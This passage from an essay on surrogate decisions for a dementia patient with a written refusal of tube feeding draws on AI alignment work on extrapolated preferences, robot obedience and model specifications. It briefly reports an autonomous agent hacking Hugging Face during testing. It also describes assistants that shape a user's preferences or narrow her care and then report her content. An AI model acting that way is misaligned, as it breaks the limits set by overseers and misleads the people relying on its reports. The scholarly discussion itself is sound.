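That conclusion is too quick, because the rule gives no special weight to what happens in the meantime, which for Anna may be weeks of a treatment she refused. The kitchen robot also pauses because it expects to learn more. A trial is worthwhile only if the surrogate could learn something that would change the decision. Anna's swallowing may recover in the weeks after the stroke, she may pull at the tube or ignore it, and she may recognise her daughter on more days or stop recognising her. If none of this would change the decision, the trial is simply a decision to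 treat. Before it starts, the surrogate should write down which findings would lead to which decision, and whether to remove the tube if the trial ends and nothing has been learned.

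## Inferring what a person would want on reflection

An agent that cannot question Anna could try to work out her extrapolated preferences, which are what she would want under better conditions, such as knowing more and having longer to think. A surrogate might hope to use them to correct mistakes in her document and her behaviour. But the more these imagined conditions differ from her real ones, the less the answer depends on anything she actually decided.

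### Six targets for an AI system

The designers of a system that serves one person have to choose what it should aim at. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets, which can lead to different decisions about Anna:

1. **Instructions.** The system does what she wrote. Gabriel's warning against literal obedience is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.
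2. **Expressed intentions.** The system does what she meant, so it has to find out what she meant by no longer recognising her family.
3. **Revealed preferences.** The system does what her behaviour shows she prefers. Anna's behaviour shows preferences about food but none about tubes.
4. **Informed preferences.** The system does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
5. **Interests.** The system does what is objectively best for her, counting goods such as health, relationships and autonomy.
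6. **Values.** The system does what it morally ought to do, as Anna or her society defines that.

The orthodox legal order puts instructions and intentions first and interests last. Substituted judgment comes closest to informed preferences. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that combine several of the other targets. One such principle lets people direct the system as they like unless they would harm someone else. That helps when different people's wishes conflict, but Anna's own wishes at different times conflict with each other.

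Following a person's informed preferences would avoid many errors, but Gabriel points out that designers would then have to correct the preferences they observe, which requires normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake. A person can also be well informed, reason well and still want something that harms her.

He also notes, following the economist Amartya Sen, that people who have had little may learn to want little. Anna may have adapted in a similar way if she is happy with her days only because she can't compare them with her old ones. But this adaptation need not be a mistake, because her pleasure in a visit is real even if she would once have thought it a poor substitute for her former life.

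### Railton's ideal adviser

In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed an account of what is good for a person. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to reach his goals. What is good for A is roughly what A+ would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position. Philosophers call this an ideal-adviser theory.

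Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. Railton asks what the informed version would want in the actual person's place, because what the informed version wants for himself could be a poor guide. He has no use for more information, for instance, while the actual person may badly need some.

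Anna's adviser would know how each week would go, with and without a tube, and would say what she would want if she were the woman in the bed. Railton's theory is about what is good for someone, so in the orthodox order it belongs with best interests rather than substituted judgment. He also ties what is good for a person at a given time to facts that hold then, and leaves aside how interests change over a life. Anna's present enjoyment would be one of those facts, but it is less clear that values she held at 68 and has since lost would count.

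### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, because he didn't trust any programmer to write down the right moral principles for it. He uses "volition" for what someone would want, as opposed to what they decide. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, his decision is box A but his volition is box B.

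Yudkowsky's conditions are these:

- **If we knew more.** Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.
- **If we thought faster.** Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. Another week's thought would show him a simpler way, which he would prefer. Yudkowsky includes thinking better as well as faster.
- **If we were more the people we wished we were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred. But he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
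- **If we had grown up farther together.** People change through contact with others, so the AI should not model someone who makes every decision alone.
- **Where the extrapolation converges.** If the result depends on decisions that people have yet to make, the AI should leave their options open.
- **Where our wishes cohere.** The AI acts on wishes that many extrapolated people share. A strong, clear preference of 10% might counter a weak, confused preference of 60%.
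- **Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish.** The AI counts only the desires that people would want it to count, and it can rewrite its own method if they would want that.

The condition that wishes cohere is a rule for combining many people's volitions, so a surrogate acting for one person, as Anna's does, doesn't need it. Yudkowsky preferred to start with a collective volition, partly because he thought an individual version would make the programmers' rules for how people affect one another permanent.

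He also worried about infants and people with Alzheimer's disease, whose own volitions might lack "the moral and social complexity to want to be rescued". He would let the extrapolated majority decide what to do about them. A surrogate who decided for Anna this way would be relying on what most people would choose, as the *Quinlan* court did.

His measures of how much to trust an extrapolation are more useful to a surrogate, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, and "muddle" is how much the person's wishes contradict each other. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, ranging from a result she would readily agree with once someone explained it to one she would find incomprehensible.

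Yudkowsky thinks a human helping a friend should extrapolate only a short way from what the friend wants now, because people extrapolate badly and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", in Yudkowsky's view.

Anna can no longer consider an argument, but her surrogate can ask whether she would have accepted it at 68. Suppose she had believed that every feeding tube was permanent, and her doctors now expect her to swallow safely again within three weeks. She would probably have agreed at once that her refusal was not meant for this case. A surrogate would need far more evidence to claim that a wiser Anna would have lost her dread of dementia.

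### How each change can reverse Anna's answer

Extrapolation goes further than substituted judgment, because it may also change how much Anna knows, how well she reasons and what sort of person she is. The table adds these changes one at a time, with invented details chosen so that every step of extrapolation reverses the answer:

| What the surrogate changes | Why she might answer as she does | Answer | Place of her written instruction |
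|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the surrogate applies the directive | She wrote that she wanted no tube | No tube, if her conditions are met | Settles the matter |
| Capacity and present facts (substituted judgment) | She learns about her good days but still values independence as she did at 68 | Refuses | Strong evidence of her choice |
| Also fuller knowledge | She learns how her days feel, and they are better than she had imagined | Accepts | Evidence that new information can outweigh |
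| Also better reasoning | She realises that a tube could keep her alive after the good days have ended | Refuses | Agrees with the result but doesn't determine it |
| Also the character she wished she had | She always regretted being too proud to accept help, and is now free of that pride | Accepts | Partly the product of a trait she disowned |
| Also years of discussion with others | She comes to share a friend's view that a life should end before its last abilities go | Refuses | Agrees with the result again, for a new reason |

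Another patient might change her mind only once, or never. But a surrogate who imagines Anna only with more knowledge would give the doctors the opposite answer from one who also imagines her reasoning better, and both can claim to know what she would want on reflection. Each surrogate therefore needs a reason for stopping where they do.

Even changes that both sound like improvements can favour opposite choices. *On the limits of idealized values* describes Denny, who is inclined to buy a grand piano although he knows the money could save several lives. He would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. The essay also describes Ernesto, who is trapped by a boulder and can't bear to cut off his hand to save himself. He would want himself to do it if he could step back and think dispassionately. For Anna, picturing her present pleasures more vividly may favour the tube, while stepping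 back from them may favour refusing it.

A surrogate who extrapolates Anna's wishes starts from her document but may depart from it. Yudkowsky gives some weight to a person's actual decision, but a strong enough prediction that the person would later be horrified by that decision can override it. He also requires that people be extrapolated as they would wish to be, which could protect the document. If Anna wrote it because she distrusted what others might later conclude about her wishes, she would not want them to extrapolate beyond her words. Her surrogate would need some evidence that this was her reason.

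### An adviser who is no longer Anna

The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed version of a person, acting as an adviser, can speak for that person. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she thinks that what is good for someone must connect with what that person cares about. To understand every option, the adviser may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. Someone with no empathy, who freely points out her friends' faults, may be unmoved by the advice of an empathetic version of herself. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to.

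Railton anticipates part of this by asking what A+ would want in A's place. He concedes that A+ may be psychologically unable to set his own desires aside, and that giving someone all this information could disturb the interests it is supposed to reveal. He recommends caution about claims that ignore such interference.

Rosati also argues that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, and each life takes a certain sort of person to appreciate it fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

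David Sobel raised a similar difficulty in 1994. If the adviser learns about possible lives by living them in turn, memories of the earlier ones may affect how it judges the later ones. If it forgets each life before starting the next, it may reach several verdicts with no obvious way to combine them.

Anna's case is especially hard for such an adviser. Part of having advanced dementia is being unable to remember one's old life or compare it with the present. The adviser would have to lose those abilities to experience the condition as Anna does, and then could not report back.

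Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to theories that require knowing everything about one's options, and that she might accept a theory that requires only what the person is capable of knowing. The thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers Rosati by counting ideals among a person's motivations, so the adviser can also address what kind of person they want to be.

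These replies work best for modest extrapolation. Anna's surrogate needs a rough comparison of two options, and an adviser could help with that even if they could not rank every possible life. Asking what Anna would have wanted at 68 if she had known about tubes and her prognosis is modest enough, but asking what she would have wanted if she had experienced dementia is not.

### When reflection has no single result

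The order in which people consider the same facts may change their conclusions. Railton hoped to build up A+'s views from many small changes in belief, each with fairly predictable effects. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the result, which he called "a big 'if'". Anna might accept the tube if she first spent a week with contented patients and then read about the last stages of dementia. If she read first, she might decide to refuse it before she met the patients.

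Suppose a program simulates 100 such reflections and 60 end in refusal. If the results differ because the program lacks some fact about Anna, such as how she felt about depending on others, then 60% can be read as the probability that she would refuse, and an old letter could move that figure towards 0 or 100. If the results differ only because the order differs, no letter will help, because her reflection has no single result to discover. Yudkowsky's term "spread" covers both cases, but a surrogate needs to separate them because searching for more facts is only worthwhile in the first.

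Yudkowsky says that an AI facing too much spread and muddle should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. Anna's surrogate cannot wait long, but can stop extrapolating and rely on what she said and did.

A language model could easily write what a wiser Anna might say, but nobody has her real reflections to check it against. Park, Zou and colleagues tested their interview-based simulations on survey answers, not on what people would say after long reflection. Researchers could start by recording what volunteers with capacity think about tube feeding. A model would then predict the volunteers' views after a month of visiting dementia wards and discussing what they saw. Accurate predictions would be encouraging, but only for the kind of reflection the volunteers had done.

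### Preferences that the system can influence

A system that predicts what someone wants may also change what they want. In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, Sharadin compares medical predictors with systems that recommend videos. If designers reward a system only for accuracy, it can improve its score by making people easier to predict. He cites research on users who came to prefer extreme content after receiving recommendations based on milder content. The same effect would be much more serious in decisions about life-saving treatment.

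In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the general problem with a mathematical model in which a person's reward function can change and the AI system can influence it. They compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for and found that each one either gave it reasons to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious. In Anna's case, a system that aims to satisfy whatever she wants later can succeed by making her easy to please. If it considers only what she wanted at 68, it will ignore changes she would have welcomed.

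Sharadin's objection is weak against a model that developers train on Anna's old emails and consult once, after she has lost capacity, because the model cannot alter what she wanted at 68. The objection is much stronger against an assistant that talked with her every day for years. That assistant would have helped to form the preferences it later predicted, so its accuracy would not prove that they were hers. An assistant that organised her present care could also limit her day to the few things she never refuses, and then report that she was content.

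### Preferences without reasons

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong thing to extrapolate. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a ranking of options leaves out why someone ranks them that way. A person who puts work before relationships has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Adding "full information" doesn't solve this, because somebody has to decide what counts as full, and the preferences don't determine that.

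A record that Anna preferred no tube would have this defect, because it would omit why recognising her family mattered to her. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate lasting values from impulses and keep the reasons that connect them. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant about health, and the assistant establishes that the user cares about "vitality and joy" rather than living as long as possible.

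They describe this work as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It also wouldn't remove the need for a final preference, because Anna's doctors need a yes or a no, and two people with the same values could reasonably give different answers.

In a separate paper in 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. The role of surrogate already has such standards, written into law. But the four legal systems set different standards for cases like Anna's, so an AI system acting as a surrogate would need to know which to follow.

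### Whether a correct prediction has the authority of a choice

Suppose a program correctly predicts that Anna would refuse the tube after ideal reflection. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 article, divides substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should do what she would have decided. The program's prediction answers the question, but the moral claim still needs a separate argument.

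The philosopher David Enoch, in his work on hypothetical consent (the consent someone would have given if asked), distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own life. Non-alienation, which is close to what others call authenticity, is living in line with one's deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation because it helps show whether a decision fits those commitments, but it can't provide sovereignty, because the person never actually had a say.

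If a man takes his neighbour's car without asking, she can complain that the decision was hers, even if he is right that she would have lent it. Her complaint is weaker if she was unconscious and he needed the car to drive her to hospital, since nobody could have asked her. A surrogate with no instruction from Anna would be in a similar position, and a good prediction of what she would want might be the best remaining way to respect her. But Anna wrote something down. If she meant it as a decision, a surrogate who overrides it because a wiser Anna would have disagreed puts her authenticity ahead of her sovereignty.

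Enoch had also asked, in 2005, why anyone should idealise a person's wants if those wants are what make things good for her. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Railton has an answer, because he holds that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make water good for him, and that the adviser's opinion only reflects those facts.

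If Anna's document is evidence of her values, a surrogate can use the same answer, because better information may show that the document misstates them. But if her refusal counts because she made it, the surrogate can't set it aside just by showing that she could have chosen better.

Patients may also care about the reasons for a decision. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a 2024 review of research on predictors, distinguishes a patient's objection to a treatment from her objection to others deciding for reasons she does not endorse. Sharadin's complaint about predictors built from population data is partly about such reasons. He compares using these predictors to sentencing an offender based on how often people of the same race reoffend. A personalised predictor could better meet this complaint if it relied on Anna's own reasons, but its output would still be a prediction.

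A person can turn a prediction of her wishes into a choice if she sees it while she still has capacity. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could draft an advance directive at that stage for her to correct and approve. The approved directive would be her own, although a tired or trusting person might sign a draft that she would never have written. To reduce that risk, the predictor could show her its prediction only after she had answered the questions herself.

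## When a written instruction should take priority

Even a perfect prediction of what Anna would want doesn't account for her having written an instruction. People give four main reasons for ranking a written instruction above other evidence: she had the authority to decide, writing is good evidence of her wishes, a fixed text limits what her agent can do, and other people can check whether the agent followed it. Each reason has limits, and some can apply to a document when others don't.

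### The authority to decide

Defenders of the orthodox order hold that Anna keeps her right to refuse treatment after she loses the capacity to make decisions. Their argument doesn't require her to be good at predicting her own feelings, just as a man's refusal of an operation counts even if he refuses because he dislikes the surgeon.

The weak point of Anna's written refusal is how much she knew about the treatment. When a patient refuses treatment in person, the doctor can explain what it involves, correct a misunderstanding and ask again the next morning. Anna wrote her refusal seven years ago and can't have that conversation now, so her refusal lacks this safeguard unless she talked to a doctor when she wrote it. It seems better to ask whether she was mistaken about something her decision depended on than to require medical advice, which would exclude people who have no doctor they trust.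 A mistaken belief that tube feeding is always painful might matter, but one about how surgeons fit the tube probably doesn't.

Her values may also have changed while she still had capacity. If she reread the document and left it unchanged, someone defending her authority can fairly answer that she was free to revoke it. That answer is weaker if she had forgotten the document, because the surrogate would then be enforcing a view she had abandoned.

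### What writing adds

In *Consideration and Form* (1941), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked why courts enforce some promises only if people make them in a particular form. He gave three functions of formality. It provides evidence of the promise, makes people think before they commit themselves, and gives them a recognised way to show that they mean to be legally bound, which he called the channelling function. In the same year, Ashbel Gulliver and Catherine Tilson published a similar account of gifts and wills. They stressed that people talk loosely about what they will leave to whom, so a judge needs some ceremony to show that the person meant the words to take effect. They added that witnesses might protect the writer from fraud or pressure, though they doubted that this was still very useful.

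Anna's remark about her friend does badly by all these standards. The only evidence of it is her son's memory, nothing suggests that she thought about it first, and she gave no sign that she wanted anyone to act on it. The document does better, but how much better depends on how she came to write it. If a receptionist gave her a form to sign with other paperwork, her signature is good evidence that she signed it but very little evidence that she thought about it. A recording of a long conversation with her doctor would serve Fuller's purposes better than such a form. His argument therefore supports giving priority to deliberate instructions, and writing is only a rough sign of deliberation.

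People can also think carefully about a situation other than the one they end up in. The Uniform Law Commission reports a common complaint that directives focus on particular treatments and omit the goals and values a surrogate would need when something unexpected happens. Its model form now covers both. Anna named a treatment and two conditions but gave no reason. If she had added "because I don't want my children visiting someone who doesn't know them", her surrogate would understand much better how to interpret her good days.

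### Restraining the surrogate

Surrogates tend to assume that the patient shares their own wishes, and some have a stake in the result. Anna's son may be unable to face losing her, and another relative might want to protect an inheritance from care-home fees. An AI agent could have similar biases built in if it is supplied by an insurer that benefits from cheaper care or a nursing home that benefits from keeping its residents. Anyone who wants to depart from Anna's document has to justify doing so to people who can read what she wrote, which is harder than claiming to know what she would have said.

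Giving priority to a written instruction keeps the agent's own wishes out of the decision only if the wording is clear. Suppose a mother wrote that she did not want a feeding tube once she could no longer recognise her family. If her son wants her to have the tube, he can no longer say that she would have liked it. But he can say that she still recognises her family, and his own wishes may shape that judgement.

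AI companies have a similar difficulty when they train models on written principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. A model could try to be accurate, send the user to a doctor or reduce the user's anxiety, and these aims favour different replies. The written principles don't settle such conflicts, so annotators, the people or programs that judge which reply is better, have to decide which aim matters most. In the two safety datasets the researchers examined, annotators had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. Models trained on such choices also developed their own ways of weighing the principles.

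### Checking what the surrogate did

Anna's daughter can check what the doctors did against the words "no tube feeding", but not against "whatever Mum would have wanted", because nobody has a record of that. If a surrogate following a written instruction gets it wrong, other people can prove it.

The same advantage applies to AI systems, and two projects have depended on written rules to measure compliance. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a program that turned the published behaviour rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts. The researchers collected answers from 16 models and used language models to score how well each answer followed the rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), Guo and Wolfe of OpenAI released a set of tests for their company's rules.

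A test of compliance can't show that the standard was right. *SpecEval* found signs that some of the rules AI companies write for their models may not express what the companies intended. A model could follow such a rule perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Similarly, suppose a woman refused antibiotics in writing because she didn't want doctors to prolong her dying, and she now has a painful bladder infection that antibiotics would relieve. A surrogate who refuses them follows her instruction but leaves her in pain without serving its purpose. Surrogates need some freedom to depart from the wording in cases like this. If they record which purpose they relied on and how they know it was hers, others can check their decisions.

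### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) puts the case for inferring what someone wants, instead of obeying her, in mathematical form. In its model, a person supervises a robot, and both want the outcome that is best for her. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the price and length of a flight, and only she knows the weights. At each step she orders an action. The robot considers this order and all her earlier ones, then either obeys or does something else. In the version the paper mostly analyses, the robot's action at one step doesn't change the situation at the next.

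They compare a robot that always obeys with one that estimates the weights from her orders and takes whichever action scores best. The difference is the autonomy advantage:

*Δ* = expected value of (reward from the robot's action − reward from the ordered action)

An obedient robot has a *Δ* of zero because it does what she ordered, so a robot can help her more than an obedient one only if it sometimes disobeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the average of the weights' possible values, counting likelier values more. If its model is correct, this robot never does worse on average than the obedient one. It should obey every order only if she always orders the best action.

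A robot that learns a person's preferences from her orders will, after enough of them, obey her only when she is right. Suppose Alice has ordered fifty flights and nearly always taken the cheapest one that lands before noon. If she then orders a more expensive flight that lands at six in the evening, a robot with a correct model of her might reasonably conclude that she made a mistake. In the long run, the robot gains more from departing from mistaken orders when the person makes many of them, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less reliable evidence.

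Alice may have had a reason the robot doesn't know about. If the evening flight was the only one with room for her wheelchair, a robot that considers only price and time will override a sensible order. Milli and colleagues simulated this error with a choice of ten actions at each step. Robots whose models lacked some of the features that mattered were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much less harmful. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still gained the full advantage in the end.

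The robot that averages over the possible weights can also go wrong if it misjudges how often she makes mistakes. A simpler robot uses the weights that make her orders most probable, and in this model its actions don't change when it misjudges her reliability. Designers can also make it obey her first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. It can then detect that its model is incomplete by obeying for a trial period, ten orders in the simulation, and checking whether its features could have justified each one. If they often couldn't, it assumes that something is missing and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others' performance.

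Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. A human surrogate can apply the same caution. If the surrogate considers only Anna's pain, comfort and length of life, refusing a tube while she is content looks like a mistake. Before overruling her, the surrogate should ask whether something else matters to her, such as her independence or a dread of burdening her daughter.

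Much of the rest doesn't apply to Anna, because she gave one order and can give no more. The robot's advantage grows as it learns from a series of orders. After a single order, it still relies heavily on its initial assumptions about people. A surrogate also can't run the check for missing features on one order. The model also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same and that she orders an action for her current situation, but Anna wrote years earlier about a situation she had to imagine.

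Its measure of success also leaves out any value that having the final say might have in itself, because reward depends only on what the robot does. So someone who thinks Anna had a right to decide can accept every theorem and still think the surrogate should obey her.

### How courts treat wills

Judges have long dealt with instructions from people they can't question. Under the Wills Act 1837, an English will must be in writing and signed, with two witnesses present together when the person signs or acknowledges the signature. In the 1969 case of *Groffman*, the judge was satisfied that a document set out what the dead man wanted, but refused to enforce it because the man had acknowledged his signature to his two witnesses separately. This strict rule keeps out forgeries and passing thoughts, but it also invalidates some genuine wills.

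Some legislatures have since adopted a harmless-error rule. South Australia adopted one in 1975, and the Uniform Probate Code, an American model statute, has contained one since 1990. Under the American version, a court can enforce a defective document if clear and convincing evidence shows that the person intended it to be a will. People who follow the formalities don't have to prove their intention in another way, but a missing witness no longer automatically invalidates a will.

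England requires a witness for an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment and has no harmless-error rule to excuse a missing one. Under such a rule, a judge could treat Anna's document as binding even if nobody had witnessed it, provided her family could prove that she meant it to bind. The rule would be of little use in an emergency, when a doctor has to know at once whether a document is a binding refusal. Strict formalities are easier to defend for emergency decisions than for a decision about a feeding tube, which the family can discuss for a week.

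Courts can also correct mistakes in the text. Irving Duke wrote a will leaving his property to his wife, or to two charities if the couple died at the same moment. She died five years before he did, which the will did not provide for, and he never replaced it. In *Estate of Duke* (2015), the Supreme Court of California held that judges may correct even an unambiguous will, but only if clear and convincing evidence shows both that it contains a mistake and what the person specifically intended when writing it.

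Under the court's approach, a judge could add the missing words if Duke, when he wrote his will, meant the charities to inherit whenever his wife was no longer alive. If he only came to prefer the charities later, he needed a new will. In Anna's case, this approach would give great weight to a letter, written the same year as her document, in which she explained that she meant "once I stop knowing them reliably". Her contentment at 75 would carry no weight, because it doesn't show what she meant at 68. A surrogate who wants to use her contentment needs another argument, such as that her document is only evidence of her wishes.

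### Instructions and scope in two AI documents

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should treat instructions. The October 2025 edition ranks them in a "chain of command" (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable ones, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users, and finally defaults that context can override. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should give priority to both the letter and the spirit of a higher-ranking instruction. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one prevails.

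The model may use context to work out what a user means, but it may not pursue goals that the user never set. If someone describes a quarrel with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must not write to the colleague itself. For longer tasks, the user and the model agree on what it may do, what it may spend and when it must check back. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this agreement to a consultant's scope of work. The 2025 edition allowed no exceptions, even when going further seemed to be in the user's best interest. This puts the user's authority ahead of the model's opinion of her welfare, much as a binding refusal does.

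OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness means understanding what people intend and value rather than following their words literally. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one example, in which a model helping someone compare job offers may use her earlier remark that she likes predictable hours, as long as it shows her that assumption and lets her correct it.

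The new edition differs from the old one less than its wording suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, went through the changes and found the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. One change does affect authority. The rule that the model should limit and report side effects used to be fixed, but Infobae reports that it is now a user-level principle, a rank that users and developers could expressly override in the 2025 edition.

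OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. According to CNA, the revision came after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The case showed that advanced models can break rules while pursuing a goal they were given.

Anthropic relies more on judgment in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word meaning "happy" may like several suggestions, but someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want a new argument. Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions and accepts that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate. It also expects Claude to stay within what people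 have authorised, as a conscientious professional would, and to avoid high-stakes actions that they would forbid if asked. This last test resembles substituted judgment, but it can only rule actions out.

Both companies mostly have in mind a person who can answer questions. OpenAI's rule that the later instruction prevails includes no test of capacity, so an agent that applied it mechanically could let a confused remark Anna made at lunch cancel her refusal. The 2025 edition also required every scope to have a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new one. That is a sensible precaution for booking hotels, but an agent that managed Anna's care could leave her without food if it stopped because she hadn't renewed its authority. A human surrogate would therefore need the power to renew that authority, and Anna's basic care would have to continue in the meantime.

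### Reading an instruction as a judge would

Some researchers think designers could learn from how judges apply old texts to new cases. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that a judge and an AI model are in much the same position, because both must use rules and past examples to decide cases nobody foresaw. He draws on the legal theorists Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein. Dworkin, the defender of precedent autonomy, thought judges should look for the principles that best fit and justify earlier decisions. Sunstein describes judges as reasoning by analogy from one case to the next, often without agreeing on a deeper theory.

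Anna's surrogate could use Dworkin's method and look for a principle that explains both her refusal and the rest of her life, such as a lifelong insistence on looking after herself. The surrogate could instead use Sunstein's method and look for a similar case that Anna had an opinion on. If she used to visit a neighbour with dementia who recognised her on some days, her opinion of the neighbour's treatment could be more useful than a theory of her character.

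Caputo also quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought rules for the future are hard to write because people have "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Anna may have had both problems. She didn't know that she would have good days, and the surrogate can try to allow for that by asking what she would have written if she had known. But she may never have decided whether recognition mattered more to her than independence. If so, there is no intention for the surrogate to discover, and any reading of her document will be partly the surrogate's own choice.

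It is therefore important that someone can review the interpretation. Buyl and colleagues note that courts build up precedents slowly and can correct them, whereas a company can repeat one model's interpretation across millions of conversations at once. Anna's son harms one person if he misreads her document, but an agent used in hundreds of hospitals could apply one doubtful reading of "recognizing family and friends" to everyone who ticked that box on the Uniform Act's form.

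### Anna's case in numbers

Suppose the surrogate thinks there is an 85% chance that Anna's instruction matches what she would want in her present situation. The contrary evidence is her contentment, her reaching for food and the remark about her friend. Suppose that, taken together, this evidence is three times as likely if the instruction doesn't match as it is if it does. Bayes' rule then gives

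*P*(match | evidence) = (0.85 × 1) / (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 3) = 0.85 / 1.30 ≈ 0.65

If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, 65% is enough and the surrogate should refuse the tube. If wrongly refusing it is four times as bad as wrongly placing it, the threshold is 0.8 and the surrogate should place it. The result also depends heavily on how good the document was to begin with:

| Chance of a match before the contrary evidence | Chance afterwards | Refuse if the threshold is 0.5? | Refuse if the threshold is 0.8? |
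|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44% | No | No |
| 85% | 65% | Yes | No |
| 95% | 86% | Yes | Yes |

A document that Anna copied from a magazine might belong in the first row, and one that she discussed with her doctor and confirmed every year might belong in the last. With a threshold of 0.8, her refusal would need to start above 92% to stay above the threshold after this evidence. If it started at 85%, contrary evidence only one and a half times as likely under a mismatch as under a match would bring it below the threshold, which might surprise people who write directives.

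The factor of three is the weakest number in the calculation. Contentment counts against the instruction only if it is more likely when the instruction doesn't match her wishes. But plenty of people who would firmly refuse a tube might also be content in Anna's condition, and they would reach for food too. Most of the factor of three would then have to come from the remark about the friend, which seems too weak to support it. With a factor of 1.2, the probability falls only to about 83% and the refusal passes both thresholds. Her contentment still makes wrongly refusing the tube a more serious mistake.

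A surrogate who regards the document as a binding decision rejects this calculation once the document is valid and applies to Anna's situation. The calculation estimates what Anna would want, but she has already decided, so the surrogate follows the document whether the answer is 65% or 40%. Doctors treat patients with capacity the same way, and a surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses an amputation, even if the surgeon is 90% sure the patient will regret it.

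That surrogate also faces uncertainty, but about whether the document is valid and covers the patient's good days. Old letters and the frequency of those days help to show what it covers, but her appetite doesn't. If the document doesn't apply, it becomes evidence of her wishes, and this surrogate may have to weigh the evidence as the other surrogate does.

The two surrogates therefore disagree most sharply when the document is valid and applies, but other evidence suggests that Anna would now choose differently. The surrogate who follows the document may refuse treatment she would probably want, while the one who follows the other evidence may impose treatment she had a right to refuse. Better estimates of what she would choose now would not settle this, because the surrogates disagree about whether she was entitled to make the decision in advance.

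### Where both views agree

Both surrogates have good reason to follow a written refusal when all of these conditions hold:

- The person had capacity when she wrote it, and nobody pressured her.
- She understood roughly what the treatment does and how her illness was likely to develop.
- She named the treatment, and her present situation is clearly one that she described.
- She did not withdraw or replace the instruction while she had capacity, and there is no good evidence that she abandoned the values behind it.
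- No fact that she was unaware of, such as a good chance of recovery, removes her reason for refusing.
- Following her words serves the purpose she had in writing them.
- She foresaw the conflict that her surrogate now faces, for example by writing that the refusal applies even if she seems happy.

A surrogate who treats the document as a decision may not need every item. The last item matters most to a surrogate who treats the document as evidence, because the person's contentment now is little reason to doubt an instruction they wrote expecting to be content. Someone who agrees with Jaworska that survival can outweigh even a serious earlier wish may still object, but that objection doesn't depend on doubting what the person wanted.

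Anna named the treatment, and nothing suggests that anyone pressured her. Her surrogate doesn't know how much she understood about dementia, what purpose she had in mind, or whether her situation is the one she described. She wrote nothing about what to do if she was content.
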